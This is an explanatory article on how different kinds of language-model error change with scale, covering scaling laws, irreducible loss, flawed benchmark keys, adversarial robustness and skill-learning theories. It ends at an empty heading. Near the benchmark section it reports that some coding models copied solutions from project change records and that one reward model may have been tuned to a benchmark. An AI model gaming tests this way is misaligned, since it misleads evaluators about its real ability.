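# Which AI model errors shrink with scale and which persist

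## What it means for an error to shrink with scale

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models. Much of their improvement since about 2020 has come from scale, which means more parameters, more training text and more computing power to process it.

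Bigger models make fewer mistakes on the whole, but only some kinds of error nearly disappear as models grow. Others level off, and a few have become more common. Whether an error persists also depends on the conditions. For example, a model that gets a date wrong from memory may get it right when it can search the web. So a claim that an error persists means little unless we know what information the model has, what its training rewards, and how the test scores its answers.

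### What developers can scale

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the size of a training run with three quantities. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C is the total number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out the corrections. Repeated text counts again towards D, although a model may learn less from it than from fresh text.

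A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split and concluded that the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters and far less training text, and beat it across a wide range of tests. "Bigger" can therefore refer to a model's parameter count or to the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run go far beyond it. Van Duijn and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama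 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Developers can increase more than N and D. Pretraining, the first, long phase of training on text, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for solved problems. Developers can also use more compute while the model answers, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. This is called test-time compute, and it doesn't change the parameters. Several of these usually change at once between commercial releases, so any of them could be the reason an error becomes rarer.

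### Loss, error rate and benchmark score

Scaling research mostly measures loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text that it did not train on. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if the text repeats a popular misconception, a model lowers its loss by predicting the misconception.

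An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong by some standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule. Its score is often the percentage of correct answers, but sometimes it includes partial credit or averages results over many tasks. These measures tend to improve together, but the same progress can look very different under different marking rules.

All-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, every token has to be right, and each is right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 90%. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest of these models would more likely than not score zero, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent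 Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this reasoning to explain "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Under exact marking, performance on the longer answers jumped at the larger sizes. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. Using a larger test set, they also found that the small models scored above chance.

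*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects to the smooth measure using the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that outputs 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The smooth measure gives credit for this answer, even though it is useless to anyone who needs the total. This is a fair objection to using the measure to judge usefulness, but the smooth curve is still better for predicting how the next model will perform.

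Multiple-choice tests also distort the measurement of error, because the mark depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if it splits the other 0.6 evenly, but wrong if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and follows individual questions through five families of models. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Once the right answer's probability was compared with those of the wrong options, this held for only about 40% of questions, and converting the result to right-or-wrong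 marks weakened the link further. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how much probability a model will give to each wrong option.

Average error over many tasks is easier to predict than error on individual tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of its compute. For one training dataset, the prediction had a relative error of only 0.05%, but on four individual tasks the same method missed by between 5% and 26%. A small model already beat chance by ten points on the 17 tasks, which presumably made prediction easier. Later work gives more support for predicting accuracy directly from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*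 (2025) reports that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training text is the same, but that the curve from loss to ability varies greatly between tasks and does not always slope the same way.

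### The standard scaling law

Loss itself behaves much more regularly. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the formula that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, and N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before.
- E is the floor, or irreducible loss: what would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It stands for the unpredictability of the text itself.
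- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as N grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens, with B and b in the same roles.

E is a floor on loss, not on the number of wrong answers. Many continuations of "She opened the door and saw" are good English, so even an ideal predictor has some loss there without having made a mistake.

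The table applies the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) to three models. Each model has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before, so compute rises a hundredfold at each step. The paper tried to replicate the original fit using 240 data points reconstructed from a published graph. It obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, which did not match the published constants. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their own fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their original estimate of E was 1.69, and the true value of E is still in dispute.

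| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term, A/N^a | 0.357 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Data term, B/D^b | 0.356 | 0.153 | 0.066 |
| Loss, L (from unrounded terms) | 2.530 | 2.131 | 1.955 |

Each tenfold increase divides the parameter term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.3658, or about 2.3. Together, these two terms make up the reducible part of the loss, which falls by 56% at every step. Total loss falls by only 16% at the first step and 8% at the second because the floor stays constant. The last column is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the original fit had only about 16 billion parameters.

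The formula also shows how a curve can flatten well above its floor. If the data stays at 20 billion tokens while the number of parameters grows without limit, the parameter term approaches zero, the data term stays at 0.356, and the loss approaches 2.173. That is worse than the loss of the middle model in the table, which has only 10 billion parameters but ten times as much text. Someone who varied only model size would see a plateau and might mistake it for a limit of the technology, when it was caused by too little text.

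### The shapes an error curve can take

The same terms apply to error rates. Each invented series below gives the percentage of answers with a certain kind of error as scale grows.

| Shape | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls towards zero | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Levels off | 40 | 25 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Falls slowly | 40 | 36 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 26.2 |
| Rises | 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 28 |
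| Rises, then falls | 20 | 29 | 35 | 22 | 8 |

The error that falls towards zero halves with every tenfold increase in scale. The one that levels off has a floor of 10%, and only the part above the floor halves, from 30 points to 15 and then 7.5. The slow one has no floor and loses a tenth of its value with each tenfold increase. Yet at 10,000 times the starting scale it is still more than twice as common as the error with the floor, and it would need more than thirteen tenfold increases to get below 10%. An error can therefore persist in practice even if it has no floor, so the scaling exponent, which determines how fast an error falls, deserves as much attention as the floor.

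Researchers call the rising pattern inverse scaling and have found cases of it. They call a rise in errors followed by a fall U-shaped scaling, because performance drops and then recovers. Someone who stopped measuring at 100× would have classified that series as inverse scaling.

Performance on many tasks does not improve smoothly as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the full set of 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had drawn their 17. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved in a sudden jump. These patterns depend partly on the test setup and the models compared. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one research group's results and improved smoothly in another's, and the two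 groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses.

### How often an error occurs, and what share it makes up

The statement that a kind of error is "becoming the main problem" can refer to its rate, which is the fraction of all answers that contain it, or to its share, which is the fraction of all remaining errors that are of this kind. Rate and share can move in opposite directions.

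In another hypothetical example, three models of increasing scale each answer the same 10,000 questions and make only two kinds of mistake: arithmetic errors and false statements about obscure facts.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | 1,600 | 160 | 16 |
| Obscure-fact errors | 400 | 240 | 144 |
| All errors | 2,000 | 400 | 160 |
| Rate of obscure-fact errors | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.44% |
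| Share of obscure-fact errors | 20% | 60% | 90% |

Obscure-fact errors become rarer at each step, but by the end they make up nearly all the remaining errors. Their rate has no floor, and obscure facts don't get harder for larger models. Any kind of error gains share when its rate falls by a smaller proportion than the overall error rate. The same effect appears in the scaling law. In the worked example, the floor, E, is the same for the smallest and largest models, but it makes up 72% of the smallest model's loss and 93% of the largest model's.

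A rate also needs a stated denominator. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 questions concern obscure facts, the small model fails on 40% of those and the large one on 14.4%. Dividing by all 10,000 questions gives lower rates but the same proportional decline, provided the mix of questions stays the same. If people bring harder questions to better models, an error can become more common in use even as the model improves on every type of question. A log of user complaints that doesn't count the satisfactory answers can show each error's share of the complaints, but not its rate.

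## The floor in a scaling curve and what sets it

The standard scaling law contains a constant term, E, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a model that assigned the exact probability to every possible next word would have some loss.

### Entropy and the gap above it

Suppose that after a certain passage the next token is A half the time, and B or C a quarter of the time each. A predictor that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04, which is the entropy of the next token.

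To see why no model can beat it, write p for the true probability of a token and q for the probability the model gives it. The average loss is the sum of p × (−ln q) over all tokens. Since −ln q equals −ln p + ln(p/q), the sum splits in two:

average loss = Σ p × (−ln p) + Σ p × ln(p/q)

The first sum is the entropy, which depends only on the text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the text and the model. It is zero when q equals p for every token, and positive otherwise. (This is because ln x is never greater than x − 1, so the sum of p × ln(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero.) A model that mixed up A and C, giving C a probability of a half and A a quarter, would have an average loss of 1.21. Entropy makes up 1.04 of that, and better training can remove only the other 0.17.

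Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the terms of their formula the same way. They wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The other two terms represent the loss added by limited parameters and limited data. An E of 1.82 is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

Some natural text is more predictable than other text. Gadre and colleagues define E as the lowest loss achievable on the particular text used for testing, so legal boilerplate and poetry have different floors. A fitted E also includes any other loss that stays the same across the experiment. For example, if every model in a study could use only the last few pages as context, E would include the loss from not seeing earlier chapters, even though a model with a longer context could remove that loss.

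A high loss floor doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. When a text asks someone to name a month, any month is correct, but if all twelve are equally likely to follow, the entropy is 2.48, well above the E of ordinary text.

A model's error rate also depends on how it picks its answer. Suppose the text answers a question correctly 70% of the time and wrongly 30% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.61. A perfect predictor that draws its answers at random from these probabilities is wrong 30% of the time, while one that always gives the most probable answer is never wrong.

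### How uncertain the fitted floor is

Researchers estimate E from a fitted curve because calculating it from the text would require knowing the true probabilities. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with the original estimate of 1.69. They left out five training runs with unusually high losses, all from models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including those runs raised the estimate to 1.89.

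The table shows the loss that each set of constants gives for the three models of the earlier worked example, and for unlimited scale.

| Fit | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Unlimited scale (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.53 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.53 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
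| The same, with the five runs included | 2.53 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.89 |

All three fits agree on the smallest model, which lies well inside the range of the experiments, but they diverge as models get larger. The fits with a higher floor also have a larger scaling exponent for data (0.28, 0.37 and 0.45). Over a limited range, a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor looks almost the same as one that falls slowly towards a low floor. The largest model in the table still has between 0.11 and 0.20 of reducible loss, depending on the fit, so the remaining possible improvement is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

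Later work suggests that this problem is general. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, and searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method produces. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, but better fitting would not remove all of it. On artificial data designed to show the problem, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

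*Small-Scale Experiments* reports the same weakness for models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. Curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but had very different floors, and the paper concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off. The choice of floor also changed which of two model designs looked better. The design that was behind in the experiments eventually overtook the other when each had its own floor, but not when they shared one.

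Advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data is more reliable, because E is the same for every division and drops out of the calculation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice after varying the method in several ways, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also supports about 20 tokens per parameter.

### A floor depends on what the model can find out

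Suppose 80% of users who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the US state and 20% mean the country. If a model has to name one city, its best answer is Atlanta. However large the model is, it will be wrong for one user in five, and its cross-entropy loss can't fall below 0.50 nats. If it can ask which Georgia the user means, the minimum error rate and the minimum loss both drop to zero without any change in scale.

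On average, extra information lowers the entropy of the answer or leaves it unchanged. This is written H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X), where Y is the answer, X is the question, Z is whatever else the model learns, and H is the entropy that remains once the items after the bar are known. A model without search can only guess at the result of a match played after its training ended. A model with search can look up the result, but it still can't know tomorrow's lottery numbers.

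Arithmetic is different because the question fully determines the answer. The product of two twelve-digit numbers, for example, has no entropy once the numbers are given, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to work it out. A calculator would fix the error, and a better model or more test-time compute might too.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and doesn't shrink with more data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model can reduce. On this view, the floor E is aleatoric and the rest of the loss is epistemic.

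One criticism is that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information available. A face-down card is a matter of chance only to players who haven't peeked at it. The uncertainty in the Georgia question looks aleatoric if the model can't ask for clarification, but epistemic otherwise. For a model without search, the birthday of someone its training text never mentions is as unpredictable as a die roll, although the person's family knows it.

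The two are also hard to tell apart by looking at a model's output. A probability of 0.5 for heads may mean that the model has learned that the coin is fair, or that it has no information about the coin. A common remedy is to train several models and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but models trained on the same text can make the same mistake. When that text often repeats a misconception, the models all assign high probability to the same wrong answer, so both kinds of uncertainty look low.

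### Floors that belong to the test

A benchmark can have a floor of its own, because some of its answer keys are wrong and some questions have no single right answer. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If the model's true error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its measured error rate falls only from 14.5% to about 6%, and it can't fall below 5% even if the model is perfect.

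In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) counted faulty questions in samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions, such as a school maths problem that mentions ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. The table gives some of their counts.

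| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Badly written | Wrong key | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9% |
| SVAMP (simpler school maths) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| MMLU, high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 15% |
| SQuAD2.0, HotPotQA and DROP (reading passages) | 750 | 193 | 16 | 28% |
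| VQA v2.0 (questions about pictures) | 600 | 352 | not counted | 59% |

The paper's text gives the figure for GSM8K as 5%, but its counts come to 9%. All the counts are minimums, because the method misses a flawed question when every model gives the expected answer. Across the 14 benchmarks with both counts, 310 questions were badly written and 26 had wrong answer keys, so correcting only the keys would leave most of the floor in place.

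On most of the 15 benchmarks, flawed questions caused more than half of the apparent model errors. But real errors remained after the benchmarks were cleaned. On most benchmarks, no model scored 100%, though the models tested all dated from January 2025 or earlier. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores partly because they assumed the last 5% of errors were noise, so they had little reason to look for failures like these.

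Better models make wrong answer keys easier to find, because as models improve, they agree more often with a correct key and less often with a wrong one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. For each question, they fitted one curve on which a very strong model always matches the key and another on which it never does. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, using assessments from several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. That check is not fully independent, since the judges may share mistakes with the models whose answers were used to flag the questions.

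Some of the wrong answer keys came from older benchmarks whose questions were reused unchanged in newer ones. Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to judge the quality of answers, matched 78% of the wrong keys they detected, against 38% for similar models. This is suspicious because wrong keys should limit how high a model can score. The questions may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark.

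Correcting flawed questions can change scores considerably. *HLE-Verified* (2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Every model's accuracy rose substantially on the revised questions and by less on the full set. The models also looked less overconfident. For GPT-5.2, calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions and from 45 to 36 on the full set. Some answers that had looked like confident errors were correct but had been marked wrong. Such repairs take human work, though. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which checked part of the MMLU benchmark by hand, found that automatic repair was difficult even when the type of each error was known.

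Coding benchmarks have a similar problem, because they grade solutions by running tests, and a test can reject a program that works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a benchmark built from real software bugs, on which the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. OpenAI also found about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to be flawed and withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, so the benchmark could also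 overstate ability.

### When people misread the images too

In one rare case, researchers fitted a floor for image recognition and then examined the individual errors behind it. An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the standard version, each colour value can move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which supposedly never changes what a person sees. By 2024 the best classifiers were right on nearly all unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horse and truck, but the best accuracy on attacked images was 71%.

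Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether scale would close the gap. They trained models of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, including attacked versions. They then fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to the results, with a floor that also depended on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula predicted that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model reached 73.71%.

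That model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

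The team assumed that people would have correctly classified the 7,371 images the model got right, and estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the fitted ceiling. Without the invalid images, human accuracy rose to 96.46% and the model's to 79.49%. Invalid images therefore account for most of the human errors but only 28% of the model's.

The close match between the human score and the fitted ceiling may be partly luck, because the ceiling is a long extrapolation and the human score rests on three people who worked on the project. The number of invalid images also isn't a fixed property of CIFAR-10, because the attack tailors its changes to the model under test. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) still offers some informal support. It describes a lecture audience that saw attacked images, chose from a short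 list of classes and picked the same wrong class as the model.

A later paper, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), suggests that much of the remaining gap lies in the networks. It examines all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, including many that look like noise to a person. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. For an ordinary network, the images assigned to a class spread across about 3,060 of these directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Because each class spreads in so many directions, a small change is usually enough to move an image into another class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had classes that spread in fewer directions, but even the most robust were far from the figure for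 real photographs.

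## Why some kinds of error shrink faster than others

The loss in a scaling law is an average over every token in a test text, so it can fall smoothly while the individual errors behave very differently. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for seven Pythia models, which are open models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The average loss followed a power law for the six smallest models but not for the largest. Most tokens had almost no loss, and most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the right token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%.

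The loss curves for single tokens often looked nothing like the average curve. On some tokens, the loss hardly changed up to a certain model size and then dropped sharply. On most tokens, it fell at several different sizes. Each size had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

### Skills learned in order of use

The quantization model explains the smooth fall in average loss as the sum of many small, sudden drops. It assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, or quanta, such as continuing a numbered list, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. A network learns the most-used skills first because they reduce the average loss most. The theory also assumes that skill use follows a power law, with p_k, the share of tokens that need the k-th most used skill, proportional to 1/k^(1+a).

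The scaling law follows in a few steps. Suppose a token has a loss of E if the network has the skill it needs, and E + d if it doesn't. Once the network has learned the n most-used skills, its average loss is

L = E + d × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum of 1/k^(1+a) over all k above n is about 1/(a × n^a), so the extra loss is proportional to 1/n^a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the extra loss is proportional to 1/N^a, as in the parameter term of the standard scaling law. For data, suppose a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. D tokens contain about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill with enough examples has rank proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). The extra loss is then proportional to 1/D^(a/(1+a)), so it falls more slowly with data than with parameters.

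Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent a of 0.083 in the Pythia models, which means the millionth skill comes up about 1,800 times less often than the thousandth. Fixing an error caused by lacking the millionth skill takes 1,000 times the parameters and about 1,800 times the data needed to fix one caused by lacking the thousandth, and the error doesn't shrink at all until the model learns the skill. Facts that appear only a few times in the training text also come late in this order. In this theory, a kind of error falls gradually if it depends on many skills spread widely through the order, and all at once if it depends on a single skill.

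The clearest support comes from artificial data. The researchers created 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Each input was a string of bits. Some bits identified the task, and the answer was whether three particular other bits contained an odd number of ones. As the researchers enlarged the networks and the training set, the average loss fell as a power law, while the networks learned individual tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. The mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law, but it did so here only because the researchers had made the tasks separate and given them the right frequencies.

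Evidence from real text is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients (the changes to the parameters that would improve each prediction). Many groups made sense, such as one of numbers that continue a sequence. If group sizes reflect how often a network uses each skill, they should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which fits the theory but would fit other values too. The predicted 1.08 is based on a parameter exponent of 0.083, which comes from a curve without a floor. Besiroglu and colleagues included a floor in their fit to the Chinchilla models and found a parameter exponent of 0.35. That would imply an exponent of 1.35 for group sizes, which is also within the margin.

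### Objections to the quantization model

Predictions of most tokens improve gradually, so the theory holds only if most predictions depend on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation.

The theory also seems to underestimate the benefit of longer training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually gives too low an exponent for training steps. The theory assumes that a skill used half as often takes twice as long to learn, which makes sense only for the most basic training method, stochastic gradient descent. If networks instead learn skills one after another and spend about the same time on each, loss falls as quickly with training steps as with parameters. The Chinchilla refit also has a higher data exponent than the quantization model predicts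 from its parameter exponent of 0.35. The prediction is 0.26, and the fitted value is 0.37. The original Chinchilla fit, with a data exponent of 0.28, is closer to the prediction.

Skills may also depend on one another, in which case frequency alone can't determine the order of learning. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 91 small tasks. Of these, 38 combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models (1 would mean identical orders). They learned copying first, then simple world knowledge, then multistep arithmetic, and they usually learned combined tasks after their parts. The agreement between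 models depends on how one defines learning a task, since it disappeared when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score. The order of learning during training also need not match the order in which errors disappear as models get bigger.

Michaud and colleagues treated parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills a model learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on their theory to derive a scaling law in which the two limits act jointly. Under this law, repeating text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a bigger model depends on how much unique text is available.

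### Comparing two errors directly

The quantization model deals with skills that nobody can list in advance. A more practical approach is to choose two kinds of text or question and measure how the ratio of their errors changes with scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, assume that each error falls as a power of training compute, F, so that error = αF^(−β). Dividing one error by the other gives

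G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

Here G is the error of interest divided by a baseline error, γ is the ratio of their α values, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the exponent of the error of interest. If Δβ is negative, the error of interest falls faster than the baseline, and a model that started out worse on it catches up. If Δβ is positive, the error of interest falls more slowly and G grows, and if Δβ is zero, G stays the same.

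In the following example, two errors start at 20%. The slow one has an exponent of 0.05 and the fast one, the baseline, has an exponent of 0.10, so Δβ is 0.05.

| Training compute | Slow error | Fast error | Ratio, G | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100× | 15.9% | 12.6% | 1.26 | 3.3 |
| 1 million× | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 trillion× | 5.0% | 1.3% | 4.0 | 3.8 |

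A small difference in exponents takes a long time to matter, but the ratio between the two errors keeps growing with scale. The absolute difference between them can shrink at the same time. Between a millionfold and a trillionfold increase in scale, the ratio doubles while the difference shrinks. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in usefulness when models are already good.

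To measure such ratios, they trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text. Common Pile contains openly licensed and public-domain material, DCLM Baseline contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings. The training budgets ran from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. At each budget, they tried several ways of splitting compute between parameters and data and used the best one, so that a poor choice of model size would not distort the trend.

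### Academic subjects and regional Englishes

In one case study, Held and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, to compare the loss on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with the loss on other subjects. The table shows how far each group lagged behind STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
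|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → none | 8% → none |

Every gap narrowed, regardless of the training text. Most of the difference between science and the humanities disappeared with a hundred times the compute, so someone who tested only the smallest models would have wrongly concluded that language models in general are much better at science.

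Regional varieties of English did not converge in the same way. For these, the team used written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples educated speakers in different countries by a common method. Loss fell for every variety, but the gap with US English changed at different rates:

| Variety | Change in the gap with US English for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
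| Canada | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | Roughly unchanged |
| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

These slopes are small, but they can change which variety does worst. In the models trained on Common Pile, Singapore English started slightly behind Nigerian English. At the largest budget, Singapore English was about 2% behind US English and Nigerian English was about 5% behind.

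One possible explanation is the amount of each variety of English in the training text. Across ten varieties, the slope correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training text) with the number of English speakers online in each country when researchers compiled the corpus. The size of the starting gap was not clearly related to that number. The changes came from increasing model size, since enlarging only the training data for a model of fixed size improved all the varieties in parallel.

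The formula for G has no floor, which makes comparisons between kinds of text harder to interpret. Suppose two varieties have floors of 1.0 and 1.1, and the reducible loss of both falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The ratio of their total losses rises from 1.05 to 1.09, even though the model made the same progress on both. Some of the widening gaps could therefore reflect differences in how predictable the texts are, though the correlation with numbers of speakers suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation.

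Safety tests of finished assistants also show uneven progress between groups of users. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models that handle both pictures and text in several languages. Larger and newer models gave fewer unsafe responses on average, but they improved more in languages with plentiful training text. When the danger came mainly from the text rather than the picture, the gap between those languages and the others could widen.

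### Risky statements

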